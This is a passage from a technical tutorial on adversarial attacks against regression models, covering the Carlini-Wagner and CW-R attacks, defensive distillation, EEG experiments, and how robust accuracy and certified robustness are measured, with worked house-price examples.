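4. After each further run, replace the upper bound if the run succeeded and the lower bound if it failed, and try the new midpoint.
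5. Stop after a fixed number of runs, by default nine, and return the closest successful input from any of them.

The search looks for the smallest c that works. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes than necessary. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best found with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

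All these runs take time, and Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L2 and L∞ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing c to save time. This is risky in regression because the right c depends on the units of the prediction, as the house-price example below shows.

### What the attack showed about defensive distillation

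Carlini and Wagner used their attack to test defensive distillation, a defence for classifiers that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant, called the temperature. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape on the first network's output probabilities, again dividing the logits by the temperature, but deploys the second network without this division.

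Training compensates for the division by making the logits larger. At a temperature of 100, the average sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. Logits this large give one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic often rounds it to zero. FGSM then has no gradient sign to use, as when a regression residual is zero. The Carlini-Wagner penalty uses the logits directly, so its gradient isn't rounded to zero in this way.

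The attack succeeded on 100% of images against the distilled networks, both for handwritten digits and for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. On the digits, raising the temperature had almost no effect on the distance the attack needed (a correlation of −0.05). Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. The distances support this less well than the success rates do. For randomly chosen target classes, distillation raised the average L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on the digits and nearly doubled it on the photographs, from 0.33 to 0.60.

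They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by attacking an undefended network with a high κ and feeding the altered digits to the distilled one. The success rate reached 100% at κ = 40, whereas κ = 20 was enough between two undefended networks.

For both regression models and classifiers, the smallest successful change an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest one that exists.

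### A penalty for a predicted number

Carlini and Wagner, in *nn robust attacks*, their code repository, require a model that lists its number of labels and returns its scores before the conversion to probabilities. A regression model returns a single number, so a tester has to write a different penalty. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* treats the lack of a natural margin as a reason to consider only untargeted attacks. Meng and colleagues, who presented CW-R at a conference in December 2019, instead let the attacker set the margin. Their penalty is the loss from their iterative version of FGSM, the amount by which the prediction still falls short of the desired shift t:

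max{f(x) + t − f(x′), 0}

CW-R needs no κ, because adding a margin is the same as increasing t. Its penalty also changes linearly with the prediction, as the logit penalty does with the scores, so it avoids the near-zero initial gradients that made probability-based penalties hard to use.

Meng and colleagues call CW-R a target attack, although any prediction of f(x) + t or more meets its goal. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) calls an attack semi-targeted if it only has to bring the prediction within certain bounds, and targeted if it should bring the prediction as close as possible to a chosen value. By these definitions, CW-R is semi-targeted.

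Meng and colleagues are inconsistent about where they measure the shift from. Their problem statement requires the attacked prediction to exceed the true value by t, but their loss, algorithm and success rate require it to exceed the original prediction by t, which is the version they tested. For the house worth 2.5, the model's original prediction is 2.65. A shift of 0.14 from the true value means reaching 2.64, which the original prediction already exceeds, while the same shift from the original prediction means reaching 2.79.

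### The smallest change to the example house

The house-price model is linear, with weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) for floor area, age and plot size, so the answer has an exact formula. A change δ shifts the prediction by w·δ, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality w·δ is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂. A shift of t therefore needs a change of length at least t/‖w‖₂. The only change of exactly this length that works points along the weights:

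δ = t · w/‖w‖₂²

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives the equivalent result for linear classifiers, where the smallest L2 change points along the difference between two classes' weights.

FGSM with ε = 0.1 raised this house's predicted price by 0.14, or $14,000. For the same shift, ‖w‖₂² = 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.9, and the smallest L2 change is (0.124, −0.078, 0.016):

| | FGSM | Smallest L2 change |
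|---|---|---|
| Floor area | +0.100 | +0.124 |
| Age | −0.100 | −0.078 |
| Plot size | +0.100 | +0.016 |
| Rise in prediction | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| L2 size | 0.173 | 0.148 |
| L∞ size | 0.100 | 0.124 |

The L2 solution is 15% shorter because it concentrates the change on floor area, which has the steepest effect, and hardly alters plot size. But it changes floor area by more than FGSM's limit of 0.1. Neither attack is stronger in general, since each gives the smallest change by its own measure.

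This complicates comparisons at a fixed budget. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) points out that Carlini-Wagner changes are not guaranteed to stay within a given limit, and that a common workaround is to project the finished change back onto the allowed region. In the example, cutting the floor-area change to 0.1 leaves a rise of only 0.120, so the attack misses its target even though FGSM reaches it within the same limit. A tester who projects the result can therefore underestimate what an attack can achieve within the budget.

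Carlini and Wagner also designed versions for the other two measures of size. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each success, it freezes the feature that contributed least to reducing the penalty, and it stops when changing the remaining features can no longer reach the target. On the example house, it would freeze plot size first, then age, leaving only floor area to raise, by 0.14/0.8 = 0.175. This change is the longest of the three but alters only one feature.

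The distance term in the L∞ attack penalises every change above a threshold. If it penalised only the largest change, gradient descent would reduce that change while letting the second largest grow, and then swap the two back and forth. Whenever all the changes fit under the threshold, the attack lowers it by 10% and tries again. For the house, the smallest possible limit is 0.1, and the threshold would stop within about 10% of it. This search is unnecessary for linear models, because FGSM gives the exact answer in one step.

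### Why c matters

Carlini's code uses the squared distance, while CW-R uses the plain distance, and c behaves differently in the two cases. Consider changes of length s along the weights of the example model. Each raises the prediction by ‖w‖₂s, or about 0.949s. Until the prediction reaches the target, the CW-R objective is

s + c(0.14 − 0.949s)

With the plain distance, each unit of length added to the change increases the distance by 1 and reduces the penalty by 0.949c. If c is below 1/0.949, or about 1.05, the best solution is to change nothing. If c is above that, increasing s lowers the sum of distance and penalty until the shift is complete.

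With the squared distance, the objective is s² + c(0.14 − 0.949s). A small enough change adds less to the first term than it takes off the second, so the row moves for any positive c. The best length is s = 0.949c/2, which increases with c until the prediction reaches the target at c = 2t/‖w‖₂², or about 0.31.

| c | Rise in prediction, plain distance | Rise in prediction, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
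| 0.1 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A tester who ran CW-R on this model with c = 1, without trying other values of c, would conclude that the house cannot be attacked, because the original row minimizes the objective at that value.

The thresholds also depend on the unit of the prediction. If the same model predicted prices in thousands of dollars instead of hundreds of thousands, every weight would be 100 times larger, and the thresholds would fall to about 0.0105 and 0.0031. A value of c from one regression paper is therefore meaningless for another model unless the two models' predictions are on comparable scales.

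Once c exceeds the threshold, increasing it further doesn't change the best solution for a linear model. On a nonlinear model, a large c can make gradient descent follow the steepest route to the target when a less steep route would have ended closer to the original row. The search therefore looks for a c only slightly above the threshold.

### Two errors in the printed algorithm

In the version Meng and colleagues published, CW-R starts with c = 0.01, a lower bound of 0, an upper bound of 10,000 and random values of ω. In each of nine runs, it takes gradient steps on the distance plus c times the penalty. Whenever a row reaches the desired shift and lies closer to the original than any earlier success, the algorithm saves it. After each run, it updates c.

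The first error is that the altered row is defined in two different ways. It is x′ = ½(tanh ω + 1) in the distance term and the algorithm, as in the original attack, but x′ = x + ½(tanh ω + 1) in the penalty and the sentence after it. The second version adds a number between 0 and 1 to every feature, so it can't lower age, as the attack on the example house must. Using it in the penalty also means that the distance and the penalty are computed from different rows. The first version is correct, provided the tester scales every feature to lie between 0 and 1 or uses the column limits given earlier.

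The second error is in the search for c. The standard search records whether the c it has just tried succeeded, then chooses the next value. The printed version moves c to the midpoint first and then records the old result under the new value. If the first run fails at 0.01, the algorithm sets c to 5,000 and enters 5,000 as the lower bound, although it has not tried that value yet. From then on, c can never fall below 5,000. The following table compares the two searches on the example house, where c has to exceed 1.05 and both start from 0.01:

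| Run | c in the standard search | c in the printed search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 7,500 |
| 4 | 10 | 6,250 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5,625 |
| 6 | 3.25 | 5,313 |
| 7 | 2.13 | 5,156 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 5,078 |
| 9 | 1.28 | 5,039 |

The printed search also checks whether the best row saved so far meets the target, rather than the result of the latest run, so after one success every later run counts as a success too. The random start makes this worse, because a random row may have a high enough prediction to pass the test at c = 0.01, before any real search. In that case, c would jump to 5,000 and then halve after each run, reaching about 39 in the ninth run.

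These may be errors in the write-up rather than the code. In the experiments, CW-R raised the average prediction by between 0.2000 and 0.2004 for a requested shift of 0.2, so the attack evidently stopped close to its target. Saving the closest success could also have compensated for a poor search. Anyone implementing CW-R should still use the standard search and start from the original row.

### The EEG experiment

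Meng and colleagues tested CW-R on two regression tasks that use electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The first task is to predict a drowsiness index for 15 people in a driving experiment, with about 1,000 samples each. The second is to predict how fast 17 people respond to a visual signal, with 465 to 843 trials each. The researchers computed each electrode's average signal power in two frequency bands, which gives up to 64 numerical features for the driving data and 128 for the reaction-time data.

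They attacked ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. They either trained and tested the models on the same person's data (within-subject) or trained them on all but one person's data and tested them on that person's (cross-subject). An attack succeeded if it raised the prediction by at least t = 0.2. This is a substantial shift, since the models' root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) was between 0.13 and 0.24 before the attack.

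The cross-subject results were as follows:

| Task and model | Success rate, CW-R | Success rate, iterative FGSM | L2 distance, CW-R | L2 distance, iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness, ridge regression | 99.97% | 98.97% | 0.87 | 2.69 |
| Drowsiness, neural network | 100% | 99.97% | 0.40 | 1.34 |
| Reaction time, ridge regression | 99.81% | 99.94% | 0.47 | 1.53 |
| Reaction time, neural network | 99.91% | 99.56% | 0.53 | 2.31 |

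Meng and colleagues write that CW-R always had the higher success rate, but their figures show one exception, ridge regression on reaction times. The differences in success rate are tiny, but iterative FGSM needed changes about three to four times as long. Part of the gap in distance arises because iterative FGSM overshot, raising the average prediction by 0.23 to 0.26 instead of 0.2. The comparison also uses the distance measure that CW-R minimises. Iterative FGSM instead limits the largest single change, which Meng and colleagues don't report for either attack.

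Within subjects, CW-R succeeded on 99.94% of drowsiness samples and 100% of reaction-time samples for the neural network, at distances of 0.59 and 3.70. Iterative FGSM succeeded on 99.54% and 99.19%, at distances of 1.73 and 7.84. For ridge regression on reaction times, CW-R succeeded on 99.68% of samples at a distance of 6.75. To produce the same shift in the same task, the attack on the network thus needed a change seven times as large within subjects as across subjects. Meng and colleagues don't explain this difference. If both networks were roughly linear, the cross-subject network would have responded about seven times as steeply as the within-subject one.

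A successful shift doesn't always make a prediction worse. For the neural network on cross-subject drowsiness, the average prediction rose by 0.2, but the root mean squared error only from 0.21 to 0.28. Where the model had underestimated drowsiness by more than 0.1, a rise of 0.2 brought the prediction closer to the truth. The attack success rates of nearly 100% therefore measure control over the output rather than the share of predictions that become unacceptable.

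### What the attacker changed

Meng and colleagues don't say explicitly whether they altered the EEG signal or the features computed from it, but the reported distances suggest they altered the signal. Iterative FGSM could move each number by at most 0.025, so its L2 distance on 128 features could not exceed 0.025 × √128, or about 0.28, yet the reported distances run from 1.34 to 7.84. A distance of 7.84 would require changing at least 98,000 numbers, or about six seconds of signal from 64 electrodes at 256 readings per second. The paper also shows the frequencies of the changes over time, which only a signal can have.

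If this is right, the experiment shows that an attacker can control a regression model through the raw data behind its features, but it gives little information about how much the values in a table's own columns would have to change. A distance of 0.40 over thousands of signal readings is not comparable to 0.40 on a row of eight standardised features. For ridge regression, an attack on the features would not have needed CW-R, because the formula for linear models gives the smallest change directly.

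The comparison with random noise also depends on the number of inputs. Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise with roughly the same length as the larger of the two attacks' distances. The noise achieved the required shift in 0% of cases and left the average error unchanged to four decimal places. This shows that the attacks exploited the models' gradients, but noise would do better on a table with few features. On the three-feature house model, random noise of the same length as the FGSM change would raise the price by the full $14,000 about 7% of the time.

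Meng and colleagues also tested whether changes computed for one model transfer to another. Using the within-subject reaction-time data, they tested changes designed for the neural network on ridge regression, and vice versa. The second model's outputs still shifted considerably in both cases, though changes designed for the network affected ridge regression less than the network itself. They chart the average outputs but give no success rates, so it is unclear how many samples still reached the full shift of 0.2.

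Meng and colleagues conclude that black-box attacks are possible. But their test was easy, because both models used the same features and learned from largely the same people's data. CW-R also stops as soon as the first model reaches the target, which leaves no margin if the second model responds less strongly. The results for κ in classification suggest that an attacker could improve transfer by choosing a larger t than necessary, but they used only t = 0.2.

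Their experiment is an early one on two small datasets. The later paper *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* calls this attack and similar ones on EEG classifiers mostly theoretical because they are hard to use on real devices.

### Later versions for regression

Most later regression versions of the attack concern time series, where a model predicts future values from past ones. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025) applies the attack to a model that forecasts stock prices. Its penalty is the absolute difference between the prediction and a chosen target, so it discourages overshooting as well as falling short. The printed objective adds this penalty to the plain L2 distance without a constant c, which is equivalent to setting c = 1. For the example house, c = 1 is just below the threshold of 1.05, so the attack would change nothing. If prices were in thousands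 of dollars, the same objective would reach the target exactly.

*Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that forecast 96 future values of quantities such as weather readings and electricity use. It replaces the class margin with the mean squared error between the forecast and a target sequence, and also fixes c at 1. Squared error has a further disadvantage: its slope vanishes as the forecast approaches the target, while the unsquared distance term keeps pulling the input back with constant strength, so the minimum always lies short of the target. For a linear model with one output, the remaining gap is 1/(2‖w‖₂), or the whole shift if that is smaller. The example house would again stay unchanged with prices in hundreds of thousands of dollars. With prices in thousands, its predicted price would end about $5 short of the target.

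Feng and colleagues also clip the change to a budget of 0.25, so their method no longer searches for the smallest successful change. It is closer to PGD with a different optimiser and an added penalty for distance. It outperformed FGSM and PGD on all six datasets and both forecasting models. On the weather data with PatchTST, a neural network for forecasting, the average absolute difference from the target sequence was 0.216 without an attack, 0.196 under FGSM, 0.125 under PGD and 0.093 under their basic Carlini-Wagner version. The gains were much smaller on one of the electricity-transformer datasets, where the difference was 0.420 without an attack, 0.359 under FGSM, 0.357 under PGD and 0.349 under Carlini-Wagner. Their full method, which also compares the frequencies in the forecast and the target, lowered the Carlini-Wagner figures to 0.086 on the weather data and 0.340 on the electricity-transformer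 data.

*DeeBBAA* (2023) poses a problem closer to CW-R's for models that estimate the state of a power grid. The attacker looks for the smallest L2 change to the input that moves a regression network's output by more than a threshold, in any direction. The attacker trains this network on incomplete historical data as a substitute for the real estimator, hoping the changes will transfer.

None of these later versions targets ordinary tabular data, and CW-R hasn't become a standard test even for EEG models. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) cites Meng and colleagues as among the first to attack EEG regression, but its experiments focus on FGSM and PGD.

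## How is robust accuracy measured when no prediction is simply right or wrong?

For a classifier, robust accuracy is the share of rows that still get the correct label when an attacker may alter each row within a set limit. Regression has no correct labels to count, so researchers use several other definitions. The same attack on the same model can have a success rate of 0% or 100%, depending on the definition.

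### Robust accuracy and success rate for classifiers

Robust accuracy covers all test rows, including those that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The attack success rate often covers only the rows that the classifier initially gets right. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 rows correctly, and an attack changes 300 of those labels to wrong ones. Robust accuracy is 600/1,000, or 60%. The success rate is 300/900, or 33%, and 1 minus the success rate is 67%. The general relation is

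robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

This assumes that the attacker can leave a row unchanged, so a row whose prediction was wrong before the attack still counts as wrong. Robust accuracy equals 1 minus the success rate only if the tester drops those rows from both figures.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also say that the two figures add up to 1 if and only if the attack starts only from correctly classified rows. This condition is unnecessary with their printed formulas, because both divide by the total number of adversarial examples. Each example is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so the figures always add up to 1. But if the attack also runs on the 100 rows that were already wrong, those rows count as successes, and the success rate rises to 40%.

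Papers still commonly use this shorthand. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a robustness metric for neural-network classifiers, defines adversarial accuracy as 1 minus the success rate. This can overstate a poor model's robust accuracy. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 60% and an attack success rate of 20% on the rows it classifies correctly would get 80% by this formula, although its robust accuracy is 48%.

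### Five houses

The regression measures are easiest to compare on a single example. The table shows five houses valued by the linear house-price model from the earlier sections, in units of $100,000. House C is the example house from those sections. With ε = 0.1, the worst permitted change moves each prediction by 0.14, and the attacker always moves it away from the true value.

| House | True value | Prediction | Residual | Prediction under attack | Absolute error under attack |
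|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.80 | 1.82 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 0.16 |
| B | 2.20 | 2.15 | −0.05 | 2.01 | 0.19 |
| C | 2.50 | 2.65 | 0.15 | 2.79 | 0.29 |
| D | 2.90 | 2.70 | −0.20 | 2.56 | 0.34 |
| E | 3.10 | 3.41 | 0.31 | 3.55 | 0.45 |

### Average error under attack

The simplest measure is the usual test error, computed on the altered rows x′ᵢ instead of the original ones:

MSE under attack = (1/n) Σ (f(x′ᵢ) − yᵢ)²

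RMSE under attack is the square root of MSE under attack, so it has the same units as the prediction. For the five houses, the attack raises MSE from 0.032 to 0.093 and RMSE from 0.18 to 0.30, or from $18,000 to $30,000.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* reports RMSE under FGSM and PGD. *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024) reports both MSE on unchanged rows and squared error under the worst L∞ change. It tests each model at the perturbation budget used to train it, so the results don't show how much error larger changes would cause. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* reports RMSE as a percentage of installed generating capacity, so readers can compare wind farms of different sizes.

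R² compares the model's squared errors with the spread of the true values around their mean ȳ:

R² under attack = 1 − Σ (f(x′ᵢ) − yᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the model does no better than predicting the mean for every row. For the five houses, the attack lowers R² from 0.85 to 0.58. If the true values lay half as far apart and the residuals stayed the same, R² would fall from 0.41 to −0.69, although the attack would add the same number of dollars of error. A drop in R² is therefore hard to compare between datasets.

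*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* raises each absolute error to a power q and averages the results. Setting q = 1 gives the mean absolute error, q = 2 gives the mean squared error, and q = ∞ stands for the largest error at any input. A larger q gives the worst predictions more weight. For the five houses, the mean absolute error rises from 0.146 to 0.286 and the largest error from 0.31 to 0.45.

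These averages don't show how many predictions became unacceptable. House E accounts for 44% of the total squared error under attack, although its prediction was already poor before the attack. Another model with errors under attack of 0.10 on four houses and 0.65 on the fifth would also have an RMSE of 0.30, yet four of its five predictions would still be usable.

### Counting acceptable predictions

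To count usable predictions, the tester has to choose a tolerance τ, the largest acceptable absolute error. Clean accuracy is then the share of rows with |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| ≤ τ. Robust accuracy is the share of rows for which the error stays within τ under every permitted change:

max over permitted δ of |f(xᵢ + δ) − yᵢ| ≤ τ

With a tolerance of τ = 0.25, or $25,000, the predictions for four of the five houses (A to D) are acceptable before the attack, so clean accuracy is 80%. Only A and B stay within the tolerance under attack, so robust accuracy is 40%. The attack succeeds on two of those four houses, so its success rate is 50%. As with classifiers, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times 1 minus the success rate, or 80% × (1 − 50%) = 40%. Using 1 minus the success rate alone would give 50%.

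For a linear model, the tester can calculate robust accuracy from the clean errors. The attack increases each error by 0.14, so a row stays within a tolerance of 0.25 if its clean error is at most 0.25 − 0.14 = 0.11. Robust accuracy at a tolerance of 0.25 therefore equals clean accuracy at a tolerance of 0.11.

The result depends heavily on τ:

| Tolerance τ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Success rate among acceptable rows |
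|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A tester could therefore make the same model look fragile or perfectly robust, and the best protection is to choose the tolerance τ from the application before running the attack. Researchers have picked tolerances in several ways. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) accepts weather predictions within 3 °C of the true temperature and predictions for the Ames house-price data within 15% of the true price. Without any attack, 92.61% of the weather predictions and 88.05% of the house-price predictions were within these tolerances. The paper treats these figures as upper limits on what its method can guarantee under attack. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi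 and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an error of 0.5 metres might be acceptable when locating a camera in a scene 100 metres across.

A relative tolerance such as 15% suits house prices, since an error of $25,000 matters more for a cheap house than for an expensive one. For the five houses, a tolerance of 15% of the true value ranges from 0.27 for house A to 0.465 for house E. Every prediction would stay within its tolerance under attack, so robust accuracy would be 100% instead of 40%. Because the result depends on the tolerance, a paper that reports robust accuracy for regression is incomplete unless it also states the tolerance.

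### Counting predictions that move

Another approach ignores the true value and counts how many predictions the attacker can move by at least t. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) define success this way for attacks on a steering model in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*. They train an image generator to add fog to road scenes so that the predicted steering angle changes by at least a chosen minimum. CW-R also requires a shift of at least t, but the shift must be in the direction the attacker chose.

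For the five houses, the attack can move each prediction by at most 0.14, so the success rate is 100% for t = 0.1 and 0% for t = 0.2. The drop is this sharp because the model is linear and therefore equally sensitive on every row. Nonlinear models are usually more sensitive on some rows than on others, so the success rate falls more gradually as t increases.

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) uses a related definition for models built from many decision trees. It sets limits on how much the input and the output may change, then measures the share of inputs for which no allowed input change moves the output beyond its limit. The definition suits tree-based models because it doesn't require a gradient.

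Counting shifts works even on rows whose true value is unknown, but it measures only stability. If a model predicted $250,000 for every house, no attack could change its predictions, so the attack success rate would be 0% for any positive t. At a tolerance of 0.25, however, the model's clean and robust accuracy would both be 20%, because only house C is worth close to $250,000.

A tester can avoid this problem by reporting the clean error together with the shift. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* uses the two to bound the error under attack. It adds the clean mean squared error to the mean square of the largest possible shift, then subtracts the random variation in the true values. The mean squared error under attack, measured against the average true value for each input, is between one fifth of this result and twice it. If the house prices contain no random variation,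 the result is 0.032 + 0.14² = 0.052, which gives limits of 0.010 and 0.104. The actual error under attack is 0.093. The range is wide, but it means that a model with a small clean error and small shifts cannot have a large error under attack.

### Crossing a decision threshold

Many predictions matter only because someone compares them with a threshold. Suppose a lender offers better terms on houses with a predicted value of 2.75 or more. The tester can count how many predictions an attacker can move across this threshold. The attacker can raise the prediction for house C from 2.65 to 2.79 and for house D from 2.70 to 2.84. The other three predictions are too far from the threshold, so the attacker can move 40% of the five across it.

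The attack has to match the measure. An attack that maximises the error lowers the prediction for house D, because the model already undervalues it, and so misses the crossing. That crossing corrects a mistake, since house D is worth 2.90 and should have qualified, so only house C crosses to the wrong side.

A threshold turns a regression model into a classifier with two labels, so the original definitions apply again. The model puts four of the five houses on the correct side, so its clean accuracy is 80%. The attacker can change one of those four decisions, which leaves a robust accuracy of 60%. House E stays on the correct side despite an error of 0.45, so a model can value houses poorly and still support robust decisions.

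The semi-targeted attacks in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* use a band instead of a single threshold. For example, the attacker might want every hour of a forecast to lie between 50% and 75% of installed capacity. An upper limit can help the attacker because an extreme forecast would attract attention.

### Scores for targeted attacks

A targeted attack can fail to reach its target and still ruin a forecast. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* therefore proposes one score for the damage to the forecast and another for how close the attacker gets to the target. Both range from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust).

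The Performance Robustness Score (PRS) compares the error before and after the attack:

PRS = min{exp(1 − error under attack / clean error), 1}

The Deformation Robustness Score (DRS) compares the distances from the forecast to the attacker's target:

DRS = min{exp(1 − distance before the attack / distance after the attack), 1}

The paper measures errors and distances by the RMSE over the hours of a forecast. If the attack doubles the error, PRS is exp(−1), or 0.37. If it halves the distance to the target, DRS is also 0.37. For a semi-targeted attack, the distance to the nearest edge of the band replaces the distance to the target. The Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) combines the two scores:

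TARS = 2 × PRS × DRS / (PRS + DRS)

This is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. A more general version can give one score more weight than the other.

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the predicted price of house C by 0.20, to 2.85, but can only reach 2.79. The error grows from 0.15 to 0.29, so PRS is exp(1 − 0.29/0.15) = 0.39. The distance to the target shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06, so DRS is 0.10. TARS is then 0.16.

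PRS depends on the ratio of the errors, which produces odd rankings. For house A, an upward shift of 0.14 increases the error from 0.02 to 0.16, eight times the original, and PRS is 0.001. For house E, the same shift increases the error from 0.31 to 0.45, and PRS is 0.64. By this score, the model is far more robust on its worst prediction than on its best, even though house A stays within a tolerance of 0.25 and house E was never within it. A developer could raise the score by making the clean predictions worse.

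The paper computes the scores for each forecast and then averages them, so a reader cannot recover them from average errors. For a network that predicts Germany's wind power from weather maps, an untargeted attack raised the average RMSE from 5.24% to 46.18% of capacity. Putting these averages into the formula gives a PRS of 0.0004, but the reported average PRS is 0.05. The scores are most useful for comparing attacks on the same model, where the clean errors are the same. Comparing different models also requires the errors themselves.

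### From smallest changes to a curve

FGSM and PGD need a new run for every budget. A smallest-change attack such as Carlini-Wagner instead gives each row a distance to failure, and a single set of distances yields robust accuracy for every L2 limit ρ. For a linear model, a row's error grows by at most ‖w‖₂ for each unit of length, so its distance to failure is

(τ − |r|) / ‖w‖₂

The house-price model has ‖w‖₂ = 0.949. With τ = 0.25, the distances are 0.242 for house A, 0.211 for B, 0.105 for C and 0.053 for D. House E has already failed, so its distance is 0. Robust accuracy at ρ is the share of initially acceptable rows whose distance is at least ρ:

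| L2 limit ρ | Houses that survive | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | 80% |
| 0.05 | A, B, C, D | 80% |
| 0.10 | A, B, C | 60% |
| 0.15 | A, B | 40% |
| 0.20 | A, B | 40% |
| 0.25 | none | 0% |

Robust accuracy is 60% at ρ = 0.1 but 40% at ε = 0.1, because with three features the L∞ limit allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.173. A change of Euclidean length 0.1 never moves any feature by more than 0.1. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 must therefore lie between 40% and 60%, the curve's values at ρ = 0.173 and ρ = 0.1. With hundreds of features, this range becomes too wide to be useful.

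CW-R can produce such a curve if the tester sets t separately for each row. With the same t for every row, the attack measures the distance to a fixed shift in the prediction rather than to an unacceptable error. House C, for example, fails once its prediction rises by more than 0.10 or falls by more than 0.40. As with FGSM, the tester should try both directions if the model is curved. If a search finds no successful change, the tester should still count the row as a survivor and note that the search failed, because dropping the row would make the model look less robust than the attack showed.

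*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a study of image classifiers, summarises the curve by the area under it over a chosen range of budgets. It also normalises the curve by clean accuracy, so that a model doesn't score well merely because it was more accurate before the attack. For the five houses, the area under the whole curve is 0.122, which equals the average distance to failure with house E counted as 0. Dividing by the clean accuracy of 0.8 gives 0.153, the average over the four initially acceptable houses. The area is convenient for ranking models, but two models with the same area can differ greatly in robust accuracy at a real attacker's budget.

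### What attacks and certificates can prove

True robust accuracy depends on the worst permitted change to each row, which an attack on a nonlinear model may miss. Suppose a poor attack moved each of the five predictions by only 0.04. Houses A to D would all stay within the tolerance of 0.25, and the tester would report a robust accuracy of 80% instead of 40%. An attack can therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and only lower bounds on the worst-case RMSE and the best possible success rate.

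A certificate is a proof that no change within a certain distance can make a prediction unacceptable. The share of rows with an acceptable prediction and a large enough certified distance is a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* applies certificates to tabular regression, for attackers who can alter only a limited number of features. Randomised smoothing, a common method for L2 limits, runs the model on many noisy copies of a row and combines the predictions. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) notes that this method requires no retraining.

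Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, extended the method to general regression. The tester sets an accepted range for the output and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature. If at least a share p of the noisy predictions falls within the range, then at least a share P still does so after any change of length up to

σ (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P))

Φ⁻¹ gives the value below which a given share of the standard normal distribution lies. The formula works because a limited change to the row can shift its noisy copies by only a limited amount.

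For house C, the accepted range runs from 2.25 to 2.75. With σ = 0.1, the noise gives the predictions a standard deviation of 0.095, and 85.4% of them fall within the range. If the tester requires P = 50%, the certified distance is 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.854) = 0.105, the same as the exact distance to failure. At P = 80%, it shrinks to 0.021. In practice, the tester must estimate p from a finite sample and use a cautious lower limit, which shortens the distance slightly.

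*α-Smoothing for Regression Models* shows that at P = 50% this is the same certificate as for a classifier whose two labels are "in the accepted range" and "not in the accepted range". A share of 50% is also natural because if more than half of the noisy predictions lie within a range, their median does too. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes a smoothed regression model that returns this median.

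The mean is riskier because one extreme prediction can move it arbitrarily far. Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues therefore discard a share α of the predictions at each end before averaging. Suppose each of 50 noisy predictions has a 90% chance of being acceptable, and the unacceptable ones can take any value. Without trimming, all 50 must be acceptable to guarantee an acceptable mean, which happens 0.5% of the time. Trimming 15% at each end raises the guaranteed probability of an acceptable mean to 94%, and trimming 20% raises it to 99%.

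Certificates of this kind don't always bound robust accuracy directly. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, certify that the smoothed prediction cannot move by more than a set amount from its original value. This has the advantage that a user can compute the guarantee without knowing the true value. If the noisy predictions have variance C and the permitted movement is m, their simplest certified distance is

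σ √(log(1 + m²/C))

For house C, m is 0.10, the most its prediction can rise before it becomes unacceptable, and C is 0.009. The certified distance is then 0.086, compared with an exact distance of 0.105. Zhang and Frank also derive a tighter formula that uses the gradient of the smoothed model. On a linear model, this formula gives exactly 0.105.

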